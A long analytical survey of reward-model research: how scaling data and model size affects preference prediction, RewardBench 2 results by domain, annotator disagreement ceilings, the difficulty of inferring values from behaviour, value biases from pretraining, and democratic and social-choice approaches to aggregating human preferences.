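| Kind of test | Contents | 1.5B model, with more data | 7B model, with more data | 72B model, with more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Well-written answers that contain errors, miss the point or are incomplete | Steady improvement | Steady improvement | Steady improvement |
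| Objective (6 sets) | Programming, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following | No improvement on any set | Slight improvement on two sets, decline on harder ones | Improvement on all sets |
| Subjective (3 sets) | Chatbot users' votes, trained annotators' ratings and GPT-4's choices | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement |

On the adversarial sets, the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same proportion. A reward model's tendency to prefer polished but faulty answers may therefore come partly from too little training data. Progress on the objective sets also required a large model, probably because a model can't prefer the correct solution to a hard physics problem unless it can tell which one is correct. Training on forum votes won't give a small model that ability.

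Wang and colleagues suspected that style was hiding progress on the subjective sets. To adjust for it, they combined each model's scores with the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text, using the weights that best fit the labels. This gives every model the most benefit possible from these style features, so any remaining difference between models comes from something else. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on both sets of human labels and slightly worse on GPT-4's. More training data still didn't help, and the researchers did not determine why.

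The models at first relied too much on length. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of forum pairs in which the longer reply had won but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. With more data, its accuracy rose steadily on pairs won by the shorter reply and held steady on the others. Larger models also relied less on length. This looks like growing comprehension, since the model was replacing a shortcut with a better guide to what forum voters valued. But losing that shortcut can lower a model's score on a test whose annotators like long answers.

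In another experiment, the benefit of more training depended on the test. Reward models chose the best of 256 answers to each prompt, and LLM judges rated the choices. As training went on, the chosen answers got shorter. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is told to value conciseness, the results kept improving up to 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is asked only which answer people would prefer, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000 pairs.

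Forum training did help somewhat with subjective judgments when the model was also trained on human annotations. The researchers trained the largest model on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons, with and without training it on the forum data first. With style controlled, the forum data raised the model's accuracy in predicting chatbot users' votes from 64.8% to 66.7%, and its accuracy on a set of programming problems from 70.5% to 78.8%.

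### The limit that disagreement sets

A flat curve can also mean that the test leaves no room to improve. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B on every pair in a test, and the test records the vote of one person chosen at random. A model that gives everyone the same ranking can do no better than pick the majority's favourite every time, so it will be right about 70% of the time, however much it understands. To do better, it would have to use information about who voted.

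The loss has a floor for the same reason. If the model gives answer A a probability of q, its average loss is

loss = -(0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 - q))

The loss is lowest where 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 - q), which happens when q is 0.7. The loss there is 0.61 nats, the unit for losses that use natural logarithms. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69, so learning can reduce the loss on these pairs by at most 0.08 nats. If people split 95 to 5 instead, the lowest possible loss is 0.20, and learning can reduce the loss by up to 0.49.

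Overconfidence can give a model a higher loss than if it always assigned 50% to each option. A model that picks the majority's favourite every time but gives it a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.76. A model's loss can therefore rise during training while its choices stay the same. This might explain part of the rise on *WorldPM*'s subjective sets. It can't explain all of the stagnation, because the style adjustment also corrects general overconfidence by rescaling each model's scores to fit the labels.

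The 70% ceiling applies to single votes. If the test recorded the majority of three votes, A would win 78% of the time, and that would be the new ceiling. HelpSteer2's ratings combine several annotators' judgments, so random disagreement should limit it less than a test built on single votes, but its curve was also flat. A more likely explanation is that forum voters and HelpSteer2's annotators wanted different things. Researchers would need several votes on each test pair to tell such a mismatch from a noisy test, because they could then calculate the floor and see how far above it the model is.

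### RewardBench 2 by domain

Tests with a definite right answer largely avoid this ceiling. In most of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues gave a judge one right answer and three wrong ones, and the judge scored a point only if it rated the right answer highest. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The "ties" section instead uses questions with several correct answers and tests whether a judge's ratings differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

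These are some of the leading results from the 2025 launch. The first three models are LLM judges and the last is a reward model:

| Model | Facts | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Staying on topic | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7% | 55.3% | 81.1% | 90.9% | 86.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.9% | 39.7% | 65.2% | 87.3% | 73.4% | 85.4% |
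| INF-ORM (70B, built on Llama 3.1) | 74.1% | 41.9% | 69.9% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The 25 models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 33% and 55% on precise instructions and between 73% and 97% on safety. This seems surprising at first, because safety often involves difficult values and an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u" does not.

The instruction scores are low partly because a reward model reads the answer and produces one number for overall quality, with no separate step to check for the letter u. The researchers used verifier functions to decide which answers were right because these functions check the text character by character and ignore how well it reads. They also took all four answers to each prompt from the same language model, so the answers were similar in general quality. This gives a judge that responds mainly to quality little basis for choosing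 between them.

They also matched quality because it isn't obvious whether a poor answer that obeys a constraint is better than a good answer that breaks it. A test that included such pairs would have had to count one of the answers as better. They also dropped constraints that tend to ruin an answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The resulting test measures almost only whether an answer follows the instruction, so it largely avoids the question of how much the constraint should count.

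Malik and colleagues deliberately made the safety section uncontroversial. They started from an existing list of requests that models should decline and removed four categories on which opinions differ, including subjective matters and underspecified requests. Most recent models already declined the remaining requests, so the researchers had to use models with weak safety training or instruct other models to misbehave to get enough wrong answers. The high scores show that judges recognise refusals that most developers would agree on, but not how they handle contested ones.

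The researchers also trained reward models of two sizes on the same data, which gives a more direct view of what size adds:

| Domain | Llama, 8B | Llama, 70B | Tulu, 8B | Tulu, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 74.3% | 81.3% | 73.3% | 80.8% |
| Precise instructions | 44.4% | 41.9% | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| Mathematics | 61.7% | 69.9% | 57.9% | 67.8% |
| Safety | 89.6% | 88.4% | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| Staying on topic | 90.7% | 86.5% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
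| Ties | 76.4% | 88.3% | 60.6% | 83.1% |

The larger models were better at facts, mathematics and ties, but no better at precise instructions or safety, and worse at spotting answers that strayed off topic. The instruction section has only 160 prompts, so the small drops there amount to three or four prompts. The comparison also slightly favours the smaller models, because the researchers tried more training settings on them and reported the best result. Even so, comprehension doesn't behave like a single ability that grows with size. Extra parameters seem to add knowledge, but handling a constraint on letters requires a procedure. The starting model also matters. A reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong at mathematics, scored 71.6% in that domain, higher than both 70-billion-parameter models.

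Scores on Malik and colleagues' test have risen since its launch, when the best average was 77.2%. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.1% for a newer reward model with only 8 billion parameters. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 91.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, but those two figures aren't comparable with the others because the judges saw two answers at a time instead of picking one from four. An older reward model that scored 71.7% at launch gets 79.7% in the easier two-answer format. A Stanford database of test results, which has records for 188 models and systems, lists the test as not yet saturated.

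### Gains without human labels

If a skill is mostly comprehension, a reward model might acquire it without anyone stating a preference. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, a 2026 paper, tests this by building comparisons from the beginnings and endings of ordinary web documents, without annotators' judgments. Training on 11 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points on average and by up to 16.1 points on mathematics. Accuracy on safety and general questions also rose. When used to select other models' answers to mathematical problems or to train those models, the reward models matched or beat others of similar size that had learned from labels.

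People still wrote the documents, and someone who continues a proof correctly gives an example of good reasoning without comparing it with an alternative. The gains are also largest on questions with right or wrong answers, and RewardBench 2 leaves out the safety questions on which people disagree. The result is good evidence that models can learn much of the comprehension component from text. We can infer little from it about contested choices, because the test contains almost none.

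A judge can also improve by doing more work on each comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to reason either broadly, by covering many criteria, or deeply, by solving the user's problem first and then checking the answers against its solution. After the first stage of training, broad reasoning raised accuracy on preference tests from 68.2% to 69.3% and lowered it on correctness tests from 72.2% to 70.2%. Deep reasoning lowered preference accuracy to 65.9% and raised correctness accuracy to 72.8%.

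In the second stage, the researchers rewarded the judge for correct verdicts. A judge that had learned both styles gained 5.2 points on correctness and 2.6 on preference, while one that had learned neither gained 4.2 and 0.7. The extra training helped both judges more on questions with right answers. The contrast between the two styles became less clear, since the deep reasoner caught up with the broad one on preference tests.

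Some of the "preference" tests also involve comprehension. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and the judge must choose between a detailed reply in English and a reply in Japanese. The deep reasoner mainly analyzed the history and chose the English reply, while the broad reasoner considered the language and chose the Japanese one, as the annotators had. Replying in the user's language is an implied instruction, so a judge that learns to check for it understands requests better.

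### Creative writing without the errors

Creative writing should be a hard test of the claim that judgments of quality rest on understanding. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 pairs of stories, poems, speeches and other pieces in English and Chinese, all written by language models. They first removed pieces with factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the prompt. Annotators experienced in creative writing then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same piece and the scores differed by at least a point.

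Four ordinary reward models, which output a score without giving reasons, averaged 52.7% once the errors were removed, barely better than chance. (Two of the eight sets of results behind this average come from different models but match in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying mistake.) One model with 27 billion parameters did no better than a version with 8 billion. The near-chance average suggests that much of these models' success on other tests comes from spotting errors.

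RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging, was right on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese ones. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging creative quality requires explicit reasoning, but the evidence is thin because the 81.8% comes from one model in one language. Two other reasoning reward models, one of them the same size as RM-R1, scored between 50% and 63%. Fourteen general-purpose language models used as judges without special training averaged 53.9%. Those that reasoned at length did no better than the others, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English.

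The one high-scoring model predicted four out of five of the annotators' choices, which it could not have done if those choices were purely personal taste. Some of what looks like taste in this test must therefore be a pattern that a judge can learn. The annotators' guidelines suggest what that pattern might be. They describe formulaic work as following a rigid template, for example by starting every paragraph with a subheading, and competent work as well structured but predictable. A reader has to know a lot of other writing to recognise that a plot is predictable, and two well-read people may often agree about it.

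Several features of the test limit what this result shows. The annotators had eight hours of training, including group discussions of their disagreements, so part of the pattern could come from rules they learned together. The selection rule also removed the pairs on which they differed most. Although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched in length, the preferred English pieces varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, which could have given a judge an extra clue. The result shows that trained readers' shared verdicts are partly predictable, but untrained readers might agree much less about which story they enjoyed.

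The general-purpose judges were also at a disadvantage because their instructions listed creativity, style and emotional resonance as things to consider, but didn't include the detailed guidelines the annotators had learned. Some might have done much better with a clear description of what to look for.

### Everyday requests

Jia and colleagues tested what such a description adds, using 10,794 comparisons by users of the LMArena website. The requests were creative or practical and didn't depend on technical accuracy. Users had named a winner in 78.8% of cases, but two annotators who looked at 50 of the comparisons found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of them.

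Seven reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 spanned about 25 points, from 59.0% to 84.1%, but their accuracy in predicting the users' choices spanned less than 9 points, from 60.0% to 68.7%. The three best models on RewardBench 2 were also the three best at predicting the users' choices, which suggests that comprehension still helps a little with everyday requests.

A reward model can predict people's preferences more often than two people agree with each other, so the 70% to 80% agreement in earlier datasets isn't necessarily a cap on what a model can achieve, as Jia and colleagues treat it. Suppose people are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two people will agree 70% of the time, and the best possible ranking will also be right 70% of the time. If people instead split 82 to 18 on every pair, two people will still agree about 70% of the time, but the best ranking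 will be right 82% of the time. With 70% agreement, the best reward model could therefore be almost at its limit or 13 points below it.

To find out what users might have wanted, the researchers had GPT-4o read each pair of answers and write a set of criteria favouring each answer. As a group, the criteria for winning answers did not differ from those for losing answers. Some users had chosen the detailed answer and others the concise one.

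They then gave judges one set of criteria and asked which answer fitted it better:

| Judge | Criteria that favour the user's choice | Criteria that favour the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 64.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 86.2% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 90.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3, 4B, trained for the task | 97.0% | 97.5% |

Once someone has said what they want, deciding which answer fits is mostly comprehension, and larger models are better at it. Without those criteria, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model agreed with the users only 59.5% of the time, and training it on their choices raised this to just 64.6%.

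The scores near 95% are inflated because GPT-4o wrote the criteria while looking at the same two answers. If one answer is long and the other short, a criterion like "prefers detailed analysis" nearly reveals the choice. GPT-4o was also guessing at the users' reasons, which may have been different. The right-hand column shows that untrained judges were less accurate when the criteria went against the user's original choice, so they seem to have absorbed popular preferences that influence their verdicts even when the instructions ask for something else.

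Changing the criterion can reverse a ranking of chatbots. When Jia and colleagues used their trained judge to rank 12 chatbots, DeepSeek-R1 came first for in-depth analysis and last for conciseness, and the reverse was true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same judge produced both rankings, so improving its understanding would not show which criterion a developer ought to use.

### Predicting how people will split

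How many people will prefer each answer is a factual question, so larger models might predict it better, as they do the answers to other factual questions. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models with between 8 and 671 billion parameters the annotators' guidelines and asked what share of annotators would choose a certain label. The tasks were recognising hate speech, recognising three kinds of emotion and choosing the more helpful of two answers from HelpSteer2.

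Larger models improved more consistently at predicting the majority's label than at predicting disagreement. Performance rose with size in 87% of the settings tested for predicting the majority's label and in 73% for predicting which items would divide people. For predicting the share of people who chose each label on divisive items, it rose in 57%.

Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with the DeepSeek-R1 family, which learned to reason by training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. When the chat models reasoned before answering, their predictions on the most divisive items were off by an average of 19 to 24 percentage points, depending on the task. The R1 models did worse on all five tasks, with average errors of 22 to 26 points, and making them reason for longer rarely helped. On randomly chosen items, where people mostly agree, the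 results were mixed.

Reasoning helped the chat models, so it doesn't seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for a single correct answer makes it worse at considering several defensible ones, though they didn't test this explanation. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the finding complicates the idea that training on verifiable answers improves comprehension generally, because a model can get better at solving math problems while getting worse at estimating how people will divide over a question with no right answer.

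The errors are large for the task. The researchers chose the divisive items so that between a third and half of annotators held the minority view. Someone who knew this could always answer "50%" and never be off by more than 17 points. The models were not told this, and they mostly failed to predict that people would be closely divided. On randomly chosen HelpSteer2 pairs, the best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was only 0.23.

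Ni and colleagues trained two much smaller language models on thousands of human labels, and these were off by only 9 and 11 points on the divisive HelpSteer2 pairs. The models had probably learned what share of annotators usually takes each side, because on randomly chosen pairs from the same dataset they could barely predict which ones would divide people. On hate speech and emotions, the better of the two was more accurate than any of the large models at predicting which items would be divisive.

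## What human input supplies that scaling does not

Even a model that could predict exactly how people would split over two answers would still need information, assumptions and authority from people. Users know things about themselves that the model can't observe. Someone has to decide which of people's choices were mistakes and which reflect what they care about. A developer also needs some right to give everyone the same answer on a contested question. A better model can replace some of these inputs more fully than others.

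### Information about what a person wants

The antidepressant user may know whether they fear a relapse more than side effects, but the model lacks that information until they provide it. *EVALUESTEER* tests how well judges use such information once they have it. It creates 288 fictional users by combining 18 sets of answers from the World Values Survey with 16 combinations of style preferences. A judge chooses which of two responses suits a given user. With the user's full profile, about 200 statements on values and four on style, the best judge was right about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%.

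The full profile contained everything in the short one, so the judges had the information they needed but failed to pick out the few statements that mattered. This is a failure of comprehension, and better models should close much of the gap. The six judges were small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, and letting one of them, GPT-4.1-Mini, reason before answering raised its accuracy by 5 to 6 points when it had to follow the user's values. Part of the gap also comes from the test's design, because the researchers kept only conversations in which the larger GPT-4.1 always chose correctly from the relevant statements. That selection favored near-perfect accuracy in that condition.

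A better reader still can't recover what a user's profile leaves out. In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style. When nobody told the judges which mattered more, they chose the answer that matched the style more often than the one that matched the values, by an average of 33 percentage points. The profile didn't establish which choice was right, but the user could have told them.

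Models may be able to infer some of what users don't mention. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human values have a rational structure, so a model can infer some of a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. If a user says they need to stay well to look after a newborn, a model can infer that avoiding a relapse matters to them. This works best for things people want as a means to something else. It helps less when both a relapse and the drug's side effects would make caring for the baby harder, and the user has to decide which would be worse.

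Some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the assumption that preferences adequately represent values, partly because people construct their preferences. If the user has never compared the two risks, a model can only predict how they would respond to a particular question, and a different question might lead them to a different view. Better prediction can reduce the number of questions the user has to answer, but the user still has to make choices like this one.

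### Telling mistakes from values

Suppose an annotator prefers the friendly but false answer about antidepressants. They may care about accuracy and have missed the error, or they may have noticed it and cared more about warmth. A developer who wants to train a model on the annotator's values needs to know which happened, but the label is the same in both cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They describe a person using a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. The policy π is what the person would do in every possible situation. These are related by

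p(R) = π

Even an observer who knows π completely has one equation and two unknowns. Many pairs of values and planners fit it, including these:

- The person values nothing and simply follows π.
- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what π prescribes.
- The person has the opposite of their real values, and plans so perversely that they behave just as they do now.

Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because π already covers everything they would ever do, including how they would explain a choice if asked. An explanation helps only if we assume that people usually mean what they say.

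Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The strange pairs score well on this measure because a program that produces π needs only a few more instructions to produce them. For example, it needs little more than two minus signs to reverse a person's values and planning.

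Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable account of a person is probably longer than some unreasonable ones, since it has to specify which behaviours are biases and how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A reasonable account would have to separate the digits' effect on each price from the effect of wanting the item. They conclude that inferring values requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions.

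The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the reasonable account is longer, which is stated as a conjecture. A complicated account can still be the shortest one if people's values and biases actually produce their behaviour. The argument also seems to prove too much, since a physicist could similarly replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens, yet simplicity still seems to be a good guide in physics.

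*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* responds to the comparison with physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. But it does matter which account of a person's preferences an assistant acts on, even if two accounts predict all the same choices, because an assistant that relied on the reversed account would work against everything the person wanted. This response is most convincing for the reversed account, whose simplicity is also the hardest to dispute.

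A program could also learn people's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that assumed the student was planning well might conclude that they enjoy late nights. The researchers simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned. In one version the program knew the agents' goals in some tasks, and in another it assumed the agents planned fairly well.

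Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network's poor planning outweighed this gain. Neural networks have improved enormously since 2019, so this drawback may now be much smaller. Both versions still began with an assumption the researchers supplied, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue is necessary. The assumption also has to be accurate enough. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates, for common models of behaviour, how much ambiguity remains and how far real behaviour can depart from the model before the inferences go wrong.

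Language models offer a more promising way to get the assumptions. Because people often agree about who has made a mistake, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions. Human writing contains a vast number of these judgments, so a model trained on it may have learned the assumptions behind them. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI that understands human concepts might need only a simple reference to them. Such a model would probably guess that the annotator who chose the false answer had missed the error.

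Scaling could therefore spare people much of the work of writing these assumptions down, but it wouldn't settle whose assumptions to use when people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambling. A larger model could learn both views, but the developer would still have to decide which view determines what counts as a mistake.

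### The values a reward model starts with

If a developer doesn't make such choices, the reward model still has leanings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma language models and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In an earlier study, one developer had trained a Gemma reward model and a Llama reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored forms of "Freedom".

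Llama reward models ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, and Gemma reward models ranked words about relationships relatively high, across 54 versions of the question. The difference was one of degree, since Llama's ten highest-scoring words still included, on average, more words about relationships than about achievement.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical comparisons to find out whether more human data would remove the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two families narrowed only during the first third of training. In other runs, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly close the gap, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because the training method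 was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

Larger models didn't solve the problem. Among the language models themselves, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, Llama favoured "Freedom" relative to "Love" more than Gemma did in all 21 pairings, and the difference generally grew with size. One-word answers are an artificial test, and a preference for "Love" may have little effect on which of two medical answers a reward model prefers. Still, the experiments show that reward models trained on identical human labels can have different leanings, and that the differences are larger with fewer labels.

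*EVALUESTEER* found similar defaults in judges given no information about the user. They tended to favour answers that gave less importance to God, national pride and respect for authority. Even if a developer collects no human input on these subjects, the judge will still favour some views on them over others.

### The right to decide

Suppose a model has all the relevant information and everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake, but most users prefer the answer that leaves the choice to them and most psychiatrists prefer the answer that advises seeing a doctor. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine what could justify choosing between them. A developer could justify the choice by proving that one answer was morally right, but reasonable people disagree about what matters and about whether such questions have right answers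 at all. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to fill this "justificatory gap", as Steingrüber and Baum call it, by giving everyone affected a say.

One argument for doing so is that democracy produces better decisions. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group will almost certainly be right. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters almost never meet these conditions, and that moral experts could hold a vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. The theorem also assumes there is a right answer, which supporters of democracy may doubt. And if good decisions were all that mattered, a model that made better ones than the voters would remove the need for a vote.

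A different argument is that imposing rules on people without giving them a say is wrong even if the rules are good. Better models don't weaken this argument. An accurate poll can predict who will win an election, but the winner takes office because people voted. Steingrüber and Baum think the argument is most promising when it concerns coercion, but they see problems with each of the four claims it needs:

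- A model's rules can coerce its users. If an assistant refuses to order meat, a user who can easily buy it elsewhere isn't being coerced. They might be if everyone had to shop through that assistant.
- The coercion would be unjustified. Someone who is uncertain about moral questions in general has to explain why they are confident that coercion is wrong. There may also be rational ways to choose under moral uncertainty that would justify it.
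- A democratic procedure would justify the coercion. The procedure needs rules of its own, such as equal votes, and some people might reject those rules. People who disagree deeply might also agree on too little to guide a model.
- Leaving the decision to experts can't solve the problem. It might, if users could always switch to a model with different values.

One way to choose under moral uncertainty is to weight each moral view by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose a developer is 60% confident in a view on which the see-your-doctor answer is better by 1 point, and 40% confident in a view on which the your-choice answer is better by 2. The your-choice answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. A model could do this calculation for thousands of cases, but someone has to justify the confidence levels and the common scale for the two views.

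These objections limit the argument for democracy rather than defeat it. The argument is weak for one chatbot among many, and stronger for a model that a hospital or benefits office requires people to use. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgment with public input and preventing any one model from becoming unavoidable. They also point out that RLHF can train values into a model whether the public or a few experts chose them, so it isn't democratic in itself.

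### Combining people who disagree

Collecting everyone's preferences still leaves the problem of combining them. Social choice theory uses mathematics to compare rules for turning individual preferences into group decisions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that ordinary reward-model training already uses one of these rules. With enough data, and a reward model free to give each answer any score, the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the average chance that a person prefers it to another answer drawn from the same pool.

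Take the two antidepressant answers and the curt reply "Ask your doctor." Suppose 55% of people rank the your-choice answer first, the see-your-doctor answer second and the curt reply last. The other 45% rank the see-your-doctor answer first, the curt reply second and the your-choice answer last. If each answer is compared equally often with the other two, the results are:

| Answer | Average share preferring it | Majority contests won |
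|---|---|---|
| Your-choice | 55% | 2 |
| See-your-doctor | 72.5% | 1 |
| Curt reply | 22.5% | 0 |

In this example, the seemingly technical step of merging labels determines which answer wins. A reward model trained on every vote would score the see-your-doctor answer highest, even though 55% of people prefer the your-choice answer. If the developer first replaced each set of votes with the majority's choice, the your-choice answer would score highest. The first method follows the Borda rule, which tends to favour answers that few people strongly dislike, while the second favours answers that win the most head-to-head contests.

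The winner also depends on which answers are in the pool, even if nobody's opinion changes. Without the curt reply, the your-choice answer would win under both rules. It would also win under the Borda rule if the pool contained nine nearly identical versions of it, assuming people had no preference among the versions. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. Someone still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

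Votes also don't record how much people care. Suppose 70% of people think answer A is better by 1 point and 30% think answer B is better by 1 point. On average, A is better by 0.4 points. If the 30% instead think B is better by 4 points, B is better on average by 0.5 points, but the vote is still 70 to 30. Halpern and colleagues cite research showing that one comparison per person can't reveal such differences, but two per person are enough, under some assumptions, to recover the range of preferences in the population.

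A reward model scores all answers with the same parameters, and in some mathematical examples this makes it score one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. More flexible models may make this less likely, though researchers have also found the problem in model classes richer than the simplest one. People still have to choose the voting rule, even if a better model can apply it more faithfully.

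### Asking the public

Collective Constitutional AI, whose starting statements Buyl and colleagues used as their list of principles, is an example of a public process. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants cast about 38,000 votes on statements and contributed more than 1,100 of their own. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the organisers built a constitution from statements that had support in both groups.

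About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability.

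The exercise shows that public input can shape a model without making it less capable. It also illustrates the worry that people who disagree deeply will agree on too little. Participants were divided on a statement that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and also on the opposite statement, so neither entered the constitution. On questions like these, the trained model had to rely on its other principles and its earlier training. The organisers also made important decisions themselves, including who took part and how much agreement a statement needed to be included.

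### What fully informed people would choose

Perhaps people would agree about values too, if they knew enough. Roderick Firth proposed in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them, and is impartial, calm and consistent. Similarly, Peter Railton proposed in *Moral Realism* (1986) that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want their actual self to want. In his example, a sick traveller craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew, he would want himself to drink clear fluids.

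If these theories are right, a sufficiently capable model might be able to replace much of the human input described so far. It could work out what the antidepressant user, their family and the psychiatrists would each want after experiencing both a relapse and years of side effects. Many apparent conflicts over values might then disappear, because they arose from one side not knowing certain facts or never having vividly imagined them. If everyone's informed judgments matched, the value component, as defined here, would be empty. A user who objected to the model's answer would be rejecting something they would choose if they understood more.

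David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single person could be fully informed in the way these theories require. To compare two lives, an adviser has to know what each is like to live. But part of what it is like to live within a tradition may be never having known any other life, and an adviser who has experienced many lives can't experience that. The adviser could forget each life before living the next, but they would eventually have to remember them all together, and there is no obvious reason to trust the judgment they would make then.

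In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questioned why the adviser's judgment should matter to the actual person. What people take from an experience depends on their personality. Someone who had absorbed the experience of every possible life might have changed so much that their wishes would guide the original person no better than a stranger's.

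Those who expect people to converge would need to show that people with different starting values reach the same judgment when given the same information, even in different orders and from different teachers. They would also need to rule out that the teachers had taught everyone the same rule, and explain why an uninformed person should defer to the result. Their opponents would need to find disagreements that persist when everyone has all the relevant information. The kidney study found that many people's disagreements were stable over two weeks, but nobody had tried to give the participants all the relevant facts and experiences.

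Predicting informed choices would also run into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Suppose a user reads a moving account of a relapse and decides to keep taking the drug. The account may have informed them, or it may have frightened them into giving relapse too much weight. Treating the new choice as an improvement requires an assumption about what counts as thinking clearly.

### Where to spend human labels

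Developers can afford only so many human labels, so they have to decide which comparisons to give to people. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang et al., 2024) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if people labelled some pairs and a language model labelled the rest, then chose the mix with the best predicted result. Reward models trained on that mix did 7% to 13% better on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, than those trained on labels from people alone or from the language model alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

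*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used human labels to guide a much larger number of model labels. The researchers started with 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million. People carefully checked a small set, and the researchers tested a reward model against it. For each pair the reward model got wrong, the system looked for up to eight similar unchecked pairs. It looked for fewer when the reward model was right, and fewer still when it was also confident. Language models, given similar examples that people had labelled, then chose the better answer in each new pair.

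In a small-scale test, using language models alone to filter the data raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. This looks like strong evidence that people supply something models can't, but a second experiment suggests another explanation. The researchers varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
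|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict checking procedure | 3.2 points |

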